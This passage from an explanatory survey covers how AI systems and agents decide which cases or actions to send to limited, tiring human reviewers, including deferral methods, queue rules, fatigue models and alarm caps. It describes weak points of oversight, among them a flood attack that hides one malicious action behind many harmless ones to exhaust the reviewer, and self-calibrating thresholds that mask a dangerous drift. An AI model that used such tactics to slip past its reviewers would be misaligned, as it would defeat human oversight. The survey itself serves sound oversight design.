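In a simulation with a known answer, the two agents' true shadow prices differed by 0.481, and the counters settled at an average of 0.471. The researchers also tested the method on eight datasets, mostly with pairs of models as the agents. One pair was two tumour classifiers, each trained on images from a different hospital and each 69% accurate on images from a third. When the method divided the cases equally between them, the error rate fell from 31% to about 23%. Across all the datasets and capacity splits,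 the error rate was 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points lower than with random assignment at the same shares.

Random assignment is a weak baseline, because most deployed triggers already rank cases by some score. Only one of the eight datasets involved a person, and the researchers repeated that person's recorded labels for 200 images ten times. All the experiments treated every error as equally bad. They also revealed the outcome right after each decision, except where the method assigned cases in batches. Each agent received at least 20% of the cases, whereas the reviewers in the running example can take 1%.

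With a share that small, the choice of *η* matters. Suppose only the reviewer has a counter, with a share of 1%. Each handover adds 0.99 to the counter, and each case the system keeps subtracts 0.01. At *η* = 0.5, the value used in most of the experiments, one handover raises the price from zero to about 0.5, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. The system would then keep cases with an advantage of 0.3 until about 40 cases had passed, so harmful cases that arrive close together would mostly not reach the reviewer. At *η* = 0.05, the price rises only to about 0.05, so the system sends the second case to the reviewer.

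The drawback of a lower *η* is looser control of the workload. When both agents have counters, Wu and colleagues prove that at *η* = 0.5 a reviewer can never get more than 8 cases above the limit in total, however long the system runs. The same formula gives 44 cases at *η* = 0.05. The bound on reward allows an average loss of up to *η* per case, plus the loss from learning, so it guarantees very little at *η* = 0.5.

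Deciding in batches reduces the problem, because the system can compare cases before it fills a slot. On data about bank customers, assigning 100 tasks at a time gave slightly lower error rates than assigning them one by one. Very large batches did worse, because the system had to wait longer for outcomes to learn from. Batching suits actions that can wait an hour, but not cases where an agent can't continue until someone answers.

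### Limits for each person and each day

Assigning each person a long-run share of cases can still overload someone on a particular day. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, had already addressed this in 2024 with DeCCaF, a method that limits how many cases each person gets in a batch, such as a working day. The system applies the limits only when it assigns cases, so a manager can change them when someone is away without retraining anything.

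DeCCaF uses a classifier to estimate the chance that a case is fraudulent and a second model to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every training case. A solver then looks for the assignment of the whole batch that gives the highest total chance of correct decisions within everyone's capacity limits. In training, both models give more weight to cases where an error is more expensive.

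The researchers trained the classifier on all alarms, including those that would go to people. Some methods accept lower accuracy on the cases the classifier is likely to hand over, which can improve the combined result of classifier and reviewers. But a classifier trained this way does worst on those cases if no reviewer is available.

DeCCaF was tested on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised the alarms, which were divided about equally among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. Over six scenarios with different alarm rates and error costs, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, and the alarm model flagged 15% of legitimate applications. If a missed fraud costs 1, errors in that scenario cost 3.19 per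 100 alarms with DeCCaF, 3.5 with random assignment, and 3.55 with an earlier learned method. Learning who was good at what therefore improved on random assignment there only with DeCCaF.

The experiment used simulated analysts because almost no large public datasets include judgements from several people. The analysts' error rates depended on the features of each application but not on how many cases they had already judged, so the experiment can't show whether the limits kept anyone attentive.

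Alves and colleagues also note that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's measured performance drops, and an employer may draw the wrong conclusion. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fair and provide fresh data for retraining.

### Setting the workload during training

Other researchers build the limit into training. They usually measure it as coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone. In the running example, coverage is 99%.

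A simple way to control coverage is to penalize missing the target and adjust the penalty's weight, but this can fail badly. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) aimed for 20% coverage on a set of small photographs. With a weight of 1 the AI decided no cases alone, and with a weight of 50 it decided all of them. They narrowed the range between these weights but found no setting that worked.

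Their own method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each person and for the AI. During training, it makes the smallest change to the assignment probabilities that keeps every share within these limits. It does this by multiplying each agent's probability by a factor that shrinks as that agent's shadow price rises.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when work is divided equally. On tissue images, with the AI deciding half the cases, dividing the rest equally between two pathologists lowered accuracy from 90.13% to 89.69%. With three pathologists and the AI deciding about a quarter of the cases, accuracy fell from 97.42% to 96.35%. Without the bounds, the system had sent 46% of all cases to the one pathologist who was 99% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss small and recommend equal workloads, citing a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis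 on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. But the drop from 97.42% to 96.35% means 41% more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the best pathologist's accuracy would fall under the heavier load, which the experiment did not measure.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, require the AI to decide at least a chosen share of cases alone. Training penalises the square of any shortfall and gives this penalty more weight over time, so the system first learns to be accurate and then moves towards the target. The system can also combine a person's answer with the AI's instead of choosing one of them. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of cases the AI decides alone), it was more accurate than five other methods in all seven test settings. On chest X-rays, for example, it averaged 91.53%,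 against 90.14% for the next best method.

A designer who can't retrain a model can still control how many cases go to people. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does this with conformal prediction by adjusting a single number, the error level. Allowing more errors steadily reduces the human workload for two of its three ways of building the set of possible answers. With the third, high error levels produce more empty sets, which also go to a person, so the workload rises again. A designer should plot the workload across all error levels before choosing one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets upper and lower workload bounds for reviewers whose accuracy changes as they work. When the bounds required people to handle between 55% and 65% of cases, the model handled about 40%.

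That precision is adequate when people handle more than half the cases, but at 99% coverage a one-point error would double the running example's load from 100 alarms a day to 200 and lower the catch rate from 90% to 60%. A fixed daily count like DeCCaF's is safer than a target share when coverage is that high.

### When harmful cases are rare

Most of these results are average accuracies, which are almost useless for judging a system where one case in a thousand is harmful. In the running example, letting everything through is right 99.9% of the time and makes 10 errors a day. With the strict threshold, 3.7 harmful cases still get through each day. If reviewers also wrongly stop 6% of the 93 harmless cases they see, that adds 5.6 errors, for a total of 9.3. Accuracy barely improves, even though reviewing stops 63% of the harmful cases. Alves and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure for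 this reason and use the cost of errors instead.

Weighting errors by cost gives training the right target, but there may still be too few harmful examples to learn from. DeCCaF did worst in the two scenarios where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, which are probably the closest to AI safety. In both, its model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right worse than a coin flip would. At the lower alarm rate, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the test runs, too few to show any advantage. This is likely because the simulated analysts missed fraud in only about 0.3% of alarms, so the 2,900 training decisions for each analyst would contain about nine such misses. The reviewers in the running example miss 0.7 harmful cases a day, or about 21 a month across all kinds of case, and the team learns of those only if the harm comes to light.

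A learned trigger can also send too few cases to the reviewer because the system is usually the better choice. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one expert is best for most cases, learned triggers tend to send it nearly everything, including the few cases that need a specialist. The paper's remedy, MILD, gives each expert its own margin, which is how far the right expert's score must lead the runner-up's before training treats an example as fully learned. MILD improved on an earlier method in image classification and in choosing between language models. All the experts in those tests were models, so the results don't show how MILD would work with human reviewers who are needed for one case in a thousand.

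No ranking helps if a harmful case gets a low score. The last harmful case in the table is one of 9,800 that all look routine. Reviewing one of them reduces loss by 0.001 on average, so the case wouldn't be sent for review at any realistic threshold. Better estimates of loss or of reviewer skill wouldn't change this, because the case's score would still be too low.

Confidence can be a poor guide even when it is high. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, the score carried almost no information. Treating the score as the true chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable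 loss as using their best learning method.

A system can estimate how reliable its scores are from reviewers' decisions, but it gets those decisions only for the cases it sends. If reviewers happen to find nothing wrong in the first few cases of some kind, the system can wrongly treat that kind as safe, stop sending it, and never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still consistent with the reviews so far. Kinds of case with few reviews then keep going to a person until there is enough evidence to let the system handle them.

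Showing that a harm is rare enough not to need review takes many reviews. If a review is worthwhile only when it reduces expected loss by more than 5, a case with a possible loss of 1,000 is worth sending when its chance of being harmful is above 0.56% (5 ÷ 900). To be 95% confident that the chance is lower, reviewers would have to judge about 540 such cases in a row without finding a harmful one. This would take up all review capacity for more than five days on a single kind of case.

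A designer can reduce what the system has to learn by estimating the three parts of the saving separately. People can set the loss for each type of action in advance, since they know that deleting a customer database does more damage than misnaming a file. Seeded tests can measure the catch rate for each type. The system then has to estimate only the chance of harm, and the designer can set a minimum for that estimate for types with large losses and few reviews. With a minimum of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, an action with a possible loss of 1,000 has a saving of at least 9, so it goes to a reviewer when the cutoff is 5, however routine it looks. But these minimums can use up the reviewers' capacity. If 300 actions a day each had a possible loss of 1,000, the cutoff might have to rise until about 200 of them went unreviewed.

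## Adjusting deferral to a growing queue and a tiring reviewer

Cases arrive in bursts, reviewers take breaks, and someone who catches 90% of harmful cases in the morning may catch fewer by late afternoon. Ranking cases by expected saving doesn't account for these changes because it treats reviewer capacity as constant. A trigger can adjust by sending fewer cases when many are already waiting and by relying less on a reviewer whose accuracy has dropped. Mathematical proofs support adjusting to the queue, but the evidence for adjusting to tiredness comes almost entirely from simulated reviewers.

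### Comparing the loss with the queue

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social platforms, where reviewers can check only a small share of posts. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. The system keeps up or takes down each new post and decides whether to queue it for a reviewer, who can reverse the system's choice to keep or remove it. Platforms typically send reviewers the posts whose estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds send too many posts during a rush and too few when reviewers have time to spare.

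Their alternative, called BACID, sends a post for review only if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the average loss per period from leaving the system's own decision in place, *ℓ* is the number of periods people would keep seeing the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The product *rℓ* is the loss an immediate review would avoid. The setting *β* determines how long a queue the system will accept for a given loss.

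A wrong decision keeps doing harm while the post waits for review. Queue length is a good measure of this delay because its sum over all periods equals the total time that posts spent waiting. It therefore works as a shadow price. Unlike the virtual queue described earlier, it follows the real backlog, so it rises during a rush and falls to zero once reviewers catch up. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and takes the oldest post of that type.

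In the running example, reviewing a case like A saves 18 on average and reviewing one like B saves 3.6. If *β* is 0.5, a case like A goes to a reviewer if at most 9 similar cases are waiting, and a case like B only if at most one is. If 40 cases like A arrive within an hour and reviewers clear 12 of them, about 22 enter the queue and the system decides the other 18 itself. Those 18 contain 0.36 harmful cases on average, and any harmful case the system lets through is a suppressed alarm. Doubling *β* would let about 31 of the 40 into the queue, but the last in line would wait more than an hour and a half instead of 50 minutes.

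### What the guarantee means

Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by its regret, which is how much more it loses per period than an ideal system with the same number of reviewers but no waiting. In one of their examples, a post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The ideal system reviews half the posts immediately. A system that sends reviewers no posts loses twice as much as the ideal, and sending them every post also does badly because the queue grows until most reviews come too late to matter.

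Ignoring constants, BACID's regret comes from turning posts away, which adds at most 1/*β*, and from waiting, which adds at most *Kβℓ*, where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is now the longest time any post stays visible. These bounds are equal when *β* = 1/√(*Kℓ*), which gives a total of about 2√(*Kℓ*). If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the regret of sending everything or nothing can grow 100-fold, while the bound for BACID grows only 10-fold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that every fixed rule without randomness has some setting where it can't do better than this square-root growth.

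If the posts in the example stay visible for 10,000 periods and are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, the ideal system loses 2,500 units per period. Sending nothing for review loses 5,000, sending everything loses at least 3,333, and BACID loses at most about 2,700.

The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, its regret stayed close to zero. A rule that used arrival rates and staffing known in advance, but not the current queue, did much worse. However, the ideal system is an unusual benchmark because its reviews involve no delay. Saketos and colleagues instead compare their method with the best policy that has the same queue and is penalized for reviews and waiting, which is closer to what a designer could achieve.

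Some of the assumptions don't suit AI agents. A late review of a harmful post still helps because the post does its damage gradually, but a command that deletes a database does all its damage at once. The system has to hold that command until someone answers, and the agent loses time while it waits. The proofs also assume that reviewers are always right.

That last assumption matters when the queue is empty. When *Q* is zero, the rule admits any case, however small the saving, so reviewers who finish the important cases get routine ones next. This does no harm if reviewers never make mistakes, but with real reviewers it lowers precision and may teach them not to expect problems. The running example has 9,800 routine cases a day, enough to fill any idle time. A designer can prevent this by also requiring a minimum saving and leaving reviewers idle when no case meets it.

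The rule also needs types broad enough for similar cases to share one. If every agent action is its own type, no similar case is ever waiting, so the system admits everything. Lykouris and Weng's version for many types counts cases together if they take about equally long to review, because they delay each other by about the same amount.

### A protected place for cases that teach the system

So far the rule treats the average loss for each type as known. In practice the system has to estimate it from the cases it sends for review. A common approach is to be optimistic about reviews and assume that each would prevent as much loss as the evidence so far allows.

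Lykouris and Weng show that optimism can fail when types compete for the same reviewers. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system has data only on text posts. Text posts stay visible 96 times as long as videos, so even the most optimistic estimate of the saving for a video is below the known saving for a text post. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longest queue, so it is nearly certain that nobody ever reviews a video. The system therefore never gets the data to show that videos are usually harmful, and it keeps them all up.

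Their learning version, OLBACID, adds a separate queue that holds one case. A case enters if the queue is empty and it is still uncertain whether that type of case is harmful or harmless on average. The next free reviewer takes this case first. The ordinary rule counts only a review's benefit to the case being reviewed, while the separate queue also allows for how the result can improve later decisions. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no posts of the mostly harmful type under the optimistic version, whereas OLBACID identified the type as harmful early on.

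Having only one place for learning cases keeps them from piling up, but it doesn't limit how much reviewer time they take, because another can move to the front as soon as a reviewer finishes one. Lykouris and Weng prove that the number of such cases grows with the logarithm of the number of periods, so the interruption eventually ends. It can still last a long time when harm is rare and large, as with the kind of case that needed about 540 reviews in the earlier calculation. A designer would do better to limit the protected place to perhaps 10 cases a day and accept slower learning.

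### Planning around an assumed fatigue curve

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes FALCON, a method that drops the assumption of constant reviewer accuracy. It models a reviewer who warms up over the first few cases and then tires. If *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has judged in the session, accuracy is

*w*(*n*) = *s* + (*p* − *s*)(*n*/*n*₁)² up to *n*₁ cases, and

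*w*(*n*) = *f* + (*p* − *f*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂))) after that.

Accuracy starts at *s*, peaks at *p* after *n*₁ cases, and then falls towards a floor *f*. It is halfway between *p* and *f* after *n*₂ cases, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. One of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after 5 cases, and falls to 85% after about 38. After 60 cases it is at 73%, close to its floor of 70%.

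The basic deferral objective treats each case separately, but here each handover affects the ones that follow. FALCON therefore treats the session as a sequence of choices, each based on the current case and the reviewer's workload so far. The workload goes up by one when the system hands over a case and stays the same when it decides the case itself. FALCON then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to look for the policy that gets the most cases right over the whole session.

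The upper and lower workload limits mentioned earlier each have a penalty weight that works as a shadow price. The upper limit's weight rises when people get too many cases, and the lower limit's weight rises when they get too few. The lower limit stops the system from handling nearly every case itself once reviewers start to tire. Both limits hold on average over many sessions, so a single session can still fall outside them.

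Planning ahead changes the decision even while the reviewer is fresh. Suppose the reviewer in the example will judge 59 cases, and the system considers adding one more near the start. The reviewer would judge that case with over 90% accuracy, but every later case would come one place later, when the reviewer is more tired. Over the session, the expected number of correct answers would rise by only 0.73, the reviewer's accuracy on the 60th case. The system should therefore keep any case it is more than 73% likely to get right, even if the reviewer would currently do better.

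The researchers tested FALCON against four other methods on images of everyday objects, emotions in photographs, colon tissue and mouse bone. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it got 74.0% of the object images right, compared with 71.0% for the next best method. Its lead was 1.5 percentage points on mouse bone, 1.1 on emotions and 0.9 on colon tissue. Modelling fatigue helped most when fatigue was severe. In further tests on the object images, with each method trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points for reviewers who stayed accurate and 5.0 points for those who tired quickly.

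All the reviewers were simulated. To check the curve against human data, the researchers took figures from a published study of mammogram reading, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewer's performance declined in the same way, which is evidence that the method can handle a realistic curve.

The simulation also can't show whether it helps to save a fresh reviewer for the hardest cases, because a simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have already judged, not on how difficult the current one is. For a given number of handovers in a session, the expected number of correct human answers is the same no matter when the handovers happen. So at equal coverage, FALCON's lead must come from choosing better which cases the AI keeps, or from spreading handovers more evenly between sessions.

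The model leaves out recovery within a session, so a lunch break has no effect on the reviewer's predicted accuracy. It also treats every case as equally tiring, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes. A designer could count minutes of review instead of cases and subtract something for each break, but would need measurements to decide how much to subtract.

### Following the reviewer's recent record

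Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume a particular curve. Their system uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each case, the network receives the case itself and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. This feedback is available only for cases the system handed over, so the network uses the last known result until another arrives. They also built a simpler version that has a separate deferral rule for each position in the session and doesn't use the reviewer's record.

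To simulate reviewers whose accuracy changes realistically, the researchers looked at 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half for only 18 of them, so large declines were rare in this easy task. The researchers based their simulated reviewers on three of the 18. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and then recovered, a pattern that FALCON's curve can't represent. The third improved, then declined and partly recovered.

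The recurrent version raised accuracy over ordinary learning to defer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for these three reviewers. Replaying the workers' actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The recurrent version also did better with simulated reviewers of chest X-rays and abusive tweets. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of hospital residents but greatly exaggerated it, so that experiment is a stress test rather than an estimate of the benefit in a hospital.

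The reviewer's record contributed little to these gains. Withholding it reduced them by at most 0.36 points, and the simpler version without it did about as well. Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session the reviewer tends to be accurate, which works as long as that pattern stays the same. The record helped more when a reviewer departed from the pattern. It added as much as 0.58 points during a temporary drop of 15 percentage points in accuracy. For the reviewer who benefited most, results that arrived only every ten steps helped less than half as much as immediate ones.

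Mou and colleagues' simulated reviewers change with their position in the session, regardless of how many cases they receive, so sending them less work can't keep them fresh. FALCON's reviewers tire only from the cases they get. Real reviewers probably tire for both reasons, so a trigger that accounts for only one will sometimes misestimate their accuracy. Counting cases will overestimate the accuracy of a reviewer who gets tired by four o'clock even on a quiet day, and the time of day alone is a poor guide when the tiredness comes from a heavy morning.

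Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely hands over cases can't detect when a reviewer has recovered. They suggest sending the reviewer an occasional case to check. Most cases in the running example are harmless, so an ordinary case would reveal very little about whether the reviewer would catch a harmful one.

### When sending fewer actions catches more

Turan asks how many actions a coding agent should send to a reviewer who gets tired. Of the 125 test actions, 54 are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 are disguised or adversarial, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Another 16 look alarming but are mostly harmless. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counts the last two groups as dangerous.

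In the simulation, the reviewer's reliability after *n* reviews is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability therefore reaches its floor of 20% after 40 reviews beyond *C*. Lowering the trigger's threshold reduces the number of dangerous actions that reach no reviewer, but increases the number that a tired reviewer approves. Turan tried different thresholds to find where the total was lowest.

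| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, harm was lowest when 64% to 72% of the actions, rather than all of them, went to the reviewer. These percentages aren't suitable targets elsewhere. About two-thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, but only one case in a thousand is harmful in the running example, where sending 64% of cases would mean 6,400 a day.

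The best share also leaves the reviewer exhausted. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, sending 64% means 80 reviews, eight times the capacity. Reliability has reached its floor by then, so more reviews can't lower it further. An exhausted reviewer still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions, so sending more actions for review remains worthwhile in the model. If real reviewers stop looking altogether, the best share would be lower.

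Turan then simulated a flood, in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones, hoping to wear out the reviewer before it appears. One trigger sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, who has a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 44, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A less sensitive trigger sends only 26%, so the attack doesn't begin to succeed until there are about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that, this trigger fails in the same way, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time at about 110 harmless actions and about 80% by 250.

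The gain follows directly from how many actions each trigger sends to the reviewer. The first uses up the reviewer's capacity after about 28 harmless actions (25 ÷ 0.88), and the second after about 96 (25 ÷ 0.26). An attacker needs a little over three times as many for the second trigger, which may not be difficult if an agent can produce them automatically. The simulation also assumes that the malicious action is sent to the reviewer. A less sensitive trigger is more likely to let that action through without review, and the success rates don't include that risk.

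Both results depend on a decline in reliability that Turan assumed and did not measure. If the simulated reviewer never tired, sending everything would always let through the fewest dangerous actions, and the flood would have no effect. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers stopped only roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan describes the simulations as a reason to run a human study and proposes fitting the reliability curve to real reviewers.

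### When a good record hides inattention

A trigger that adapts to a reviewer needs a measure of how well the reviewer is doing. Mou and colleagues use the share of correct answers, which works in their photograph task because the images fall into ten equally common categories. A reviewer who stops paying attention and answers at random is right about 10% of the time, and the network's input soon reflects the drop.

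When nearly all alarms are false, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. For the running example, the table compares this reviewer with a careful one who catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly stops 6% of harmless ones.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 509 | 100 |
| Correct answers, approving everything | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers, reviewing carefully | 93.9% | 93.7% |

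At the strict threshold, the two records are almost the same. At the loose threshold, the reviewer who approves everything has the better record by more than four points, so a system that ranked reviewers by accuracy would count desensitization as improvement and might send that reviewer more cases. These figures assume that the team finds out about every mistake. If nobody notices the harm from an approved action, the system records the approval as correct, and the inattentive reviewer's record approaches 100%.

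FALCON has the same weakness if a team trains it on real records like these, because its reward counts correct answers. Its workload count also ignores how many alarms are true, so a hundred alarms add the same amount whether seven are true or none are. If the reviewer's catch rate falls because alarms are usually false, the count won't reflect the decline, and resetting it overnight is a mistake because the decline carries over to the next morning.

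The measure to follow is the catch rate on harmful cases, separate from the approval rate on harmless ones. The strict threshold sends only 7 harmful cases a day to all the reviewers combined, and seeded tests can add to these only slowly. At two tests a day, a team would have 120 after 60 working days, or 30 for each quarter of the shift. Thirty tests are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60%, but not from 90% to 80%.

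So the team can't follow a reviewer's attention from hour to hour this way, but it can build up a timetable of average catch rates by time of day and workload. Experiments by Mou and colleagues suggest that a timetable provides most of the benefit when the pattern is stable. Response times may give an earlier warning, but the team needs to check them against seeded tests, because an experienced reviewer can be both fast and careful.

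Once the team has a catch rate for each part of the day, the trigger can use it to calculate each case's expected saving. If the rate falls from 90% to 60% for every kind of case, the order of the cases stays the same. The saving from reviewing a case like A drops from 18 to 12, still well above a cutoff of 5, so a tired reviewer should continue to get those cases. Only cases just above the cutoff should drop out. If reviewers lose more accuracy on some kinds of case, such as long scripts, the order changes too.

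Mou and colleagues warn that reducing the reviewer's load can weaken oversight, because a system that rates its reviewer as less reliable will take over more decisions, and the system may be the one making mistakes. In the running example, a harmful case that the system allows without review always gets through, while even a reviewer who catches 20% would stop one in five. A reduction is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate on the remaining cases enough to offset the harmful cases the reviewer would have caught among those removed. The reduction should also expire after a break or a change of shift, because the trigger may otherwise keep withholding cases from someone who has recovered.

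## Capping the number of alarms in a live stream

Shadow prices and queue rules control the workload indirectly, by changing how valuable a review must be before the system sends a case to a reviewer. A cap directly limits the number of flagged cases to what reviewers can judge. It can be a threshold set at a quantile of recent scores, a fixed number of places in each time window, or a token bucket, which allows a steady rate plus a limited burst. With a quantile threshold or a token bucket, the system can answer a waiting agent immediately, but with a fixed number of places it must wait until the window ends to know which cases ranked highest.

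### Setting the threshold from recent scores

In the running example, reviewers can judge 100 of 10,000 cases a day, or 1%. The system can therefore set the threshold at the 99th percentile of recent scores, the value that 1% of them exceed. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) uses this rule to compare methods of predicting hardware faults. Each method raises alerts for its top 1% of scores, so they all produce about the same number of alerts.

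The rule keeps to the budget only on average. Even with a perfectly placed threshold, the daily count would typically vary by about 10 either way, the square root of the expected 100 alarms. Setting the threshold from only yesterday's 10,000 scores adds error, which raises the variation to about 14. Using several weeks of scores removes most of that error but makes the threshold slower to follow a real change.

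A single threshold can also raise alarms for the wrong cases. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) describes a system that flags the most unusual 5% of bus trips, about 57 a day, which its designers chose as a number an operator could review. Some bus lines score higher than others regardless of the day, so most of the alarms came from those lines. On the worst day in the data, the system flagged 5.7% of trips, hardly more than usual. The researchers concluded that rescaling the scores within each line would help an operator more than any change they had tried to how the system represents trips.

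For an AI agent, the equivalent of a bus line might be a type of task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that limiting the overall false alarm rate does not limit the rate within each group of tasks, and suggests a separate budget for each group. It does not claim to control the rate within each group, because several groups had too few examples to both set a threshold and check it. Rare types of agent action are likely to have too few examples as well.

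### Robots that ask for help at a target rate

In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns by copying a person who takes over from time to time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a target share of steps at which the robot asks for help. For a target of 1%, the method sets one threshold at the 99th percentile of estimated risk and another at the 99th percentile of novelty, based on the states the robot has already visited. The robot asks for help when a state exceeds either threshold. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Together these come to almost twice the target, so a designer who combines several triggers has to divide the budget among them.

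The target also limits the number of requests rather than the time the person spends on them. In successful training runs on that task, the person carried out about 44 of every 104 steps (42%), because the robot's conditions for taking back control were stricter than its conditions for asking. A cap on agent alarms also fails to limit review time unless it weights each alarm by how long its review is expected to take.

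In one study, 10 participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Participants received an average of 7.9 requests with ThriftyDAgger and 10.0 with the next best method, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks compared with 5.1. Participants also found 33 matching pairs in the game, compared with 21. At least in this small study, fewer and better-chosen requests helped both the robots and the participants' other work.

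Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that a fixed rate of help requests does not adjust as the robot becomes proficient. Their method learns a score that predicts where the robot's action would differ from the expert's. It asks for help when the score is above the 95th percentile and updates this threshold after each demonstration. With about 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, the method trained a driver that succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert was another trained program, so the experiment can't show how the requests would affect a person's attention.

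The objection also applies to deference triggers, because a quantile threshold sends about 100 alarms even on a day with no harmful cases. Like a queue rule, the threshold therefore needs a minimum expected saving per case.

False alarms are also more likely in long tasks, because every step is another chance for one. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will raise at least one. *ACRO* (2026), a method that makes a robot back up when it seems likely to fail, addresses this by taking the highest score in each successful run and setting the threshold so that about one in five of those runs would raise an alarm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that such results are very sensitive to the threshold and recommends reporting the calibration data alongside any intervention rate.

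### How a self-adjusting threshold can hide a fault

Instead of recomputing a quantile, a system can adjust its threshold after every case. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

*q* ← *q* + *η*(*e* − *α*),

where *q* is the threshold, *e* is 1 if the case raised an alarm and 0 if not, *α* is the target share of alarms, and *η* is the step size. With *α* = 1% and *η* = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and a quiet case lowers it by 0.0005. The two balance when one case in 100 raises an alarm.

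The number of alarms above target in any period therefore equals the rise in the threshold divided by *η*. Suppose a software update makes an agent more dangerous and raises every score by one standard deviation. The threshold eventually rises by the same amount, so reviewers get about 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 extra alarms in total. Alarms then return to 100 a day, however long the agent stays dangerous. If the change takes ten days, reviewers get about two extra alarms a day, which the team would probably not notice. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a target of 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations temporarily raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

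So an alarm rate that stays on target is not evidence that the agent is behaving well. The threshold is more informative, since in the example it ends up one standard deviation higher. A designer can log the threshold and require a reviewer's approval before it leaves a set range. The reviewer still has to find out whether the cases have become more harmful or only different. Atarmla proves that no detector can tell these apart from the scores alone if the harmful change looks the same as a change the detector has to tolerate.

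### Time windows and token buckets

Sending only the highest-scoring cases from each time window limits the number of alarms exactly. If the running example's cases arrive over eight hours, the system gets 1,250 an hour and can send the top 12 each hour, or 96 a day. It needs no threshold, so a general rise in scores doesn't change the number of alarms. However, if one hour contains 13 high-scoring harmful cases, at least one of them won't be sent, even if the 12 cases sent in the next hour are all harmless.

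Most agents would not have to wait for the hour to end. Once 12 cases in the current window outrank a new one, it can't reach the top 12, so the system can let it go ahead. If cases arrive in random order, only about 67 of the 1,250 rank in the top 12 when they arrive and have to wait. These are the most suspicious cases, where a delay is easiest to justify.

A token bucket, a method for limiting traffic on computer networks, gives an immediate answer for every case. Tokens accumulate at a fixed rate up to a maximum, and each alarm uses one. If the bucket gains 10 tokens an hour and holds at most 20, reviewers get no more than 20 + 10 = 30 alarms in any hour and 20 + 80 = 100 in any eight hours. When the bucket is empty, further alarms must wait or go unreviewed.

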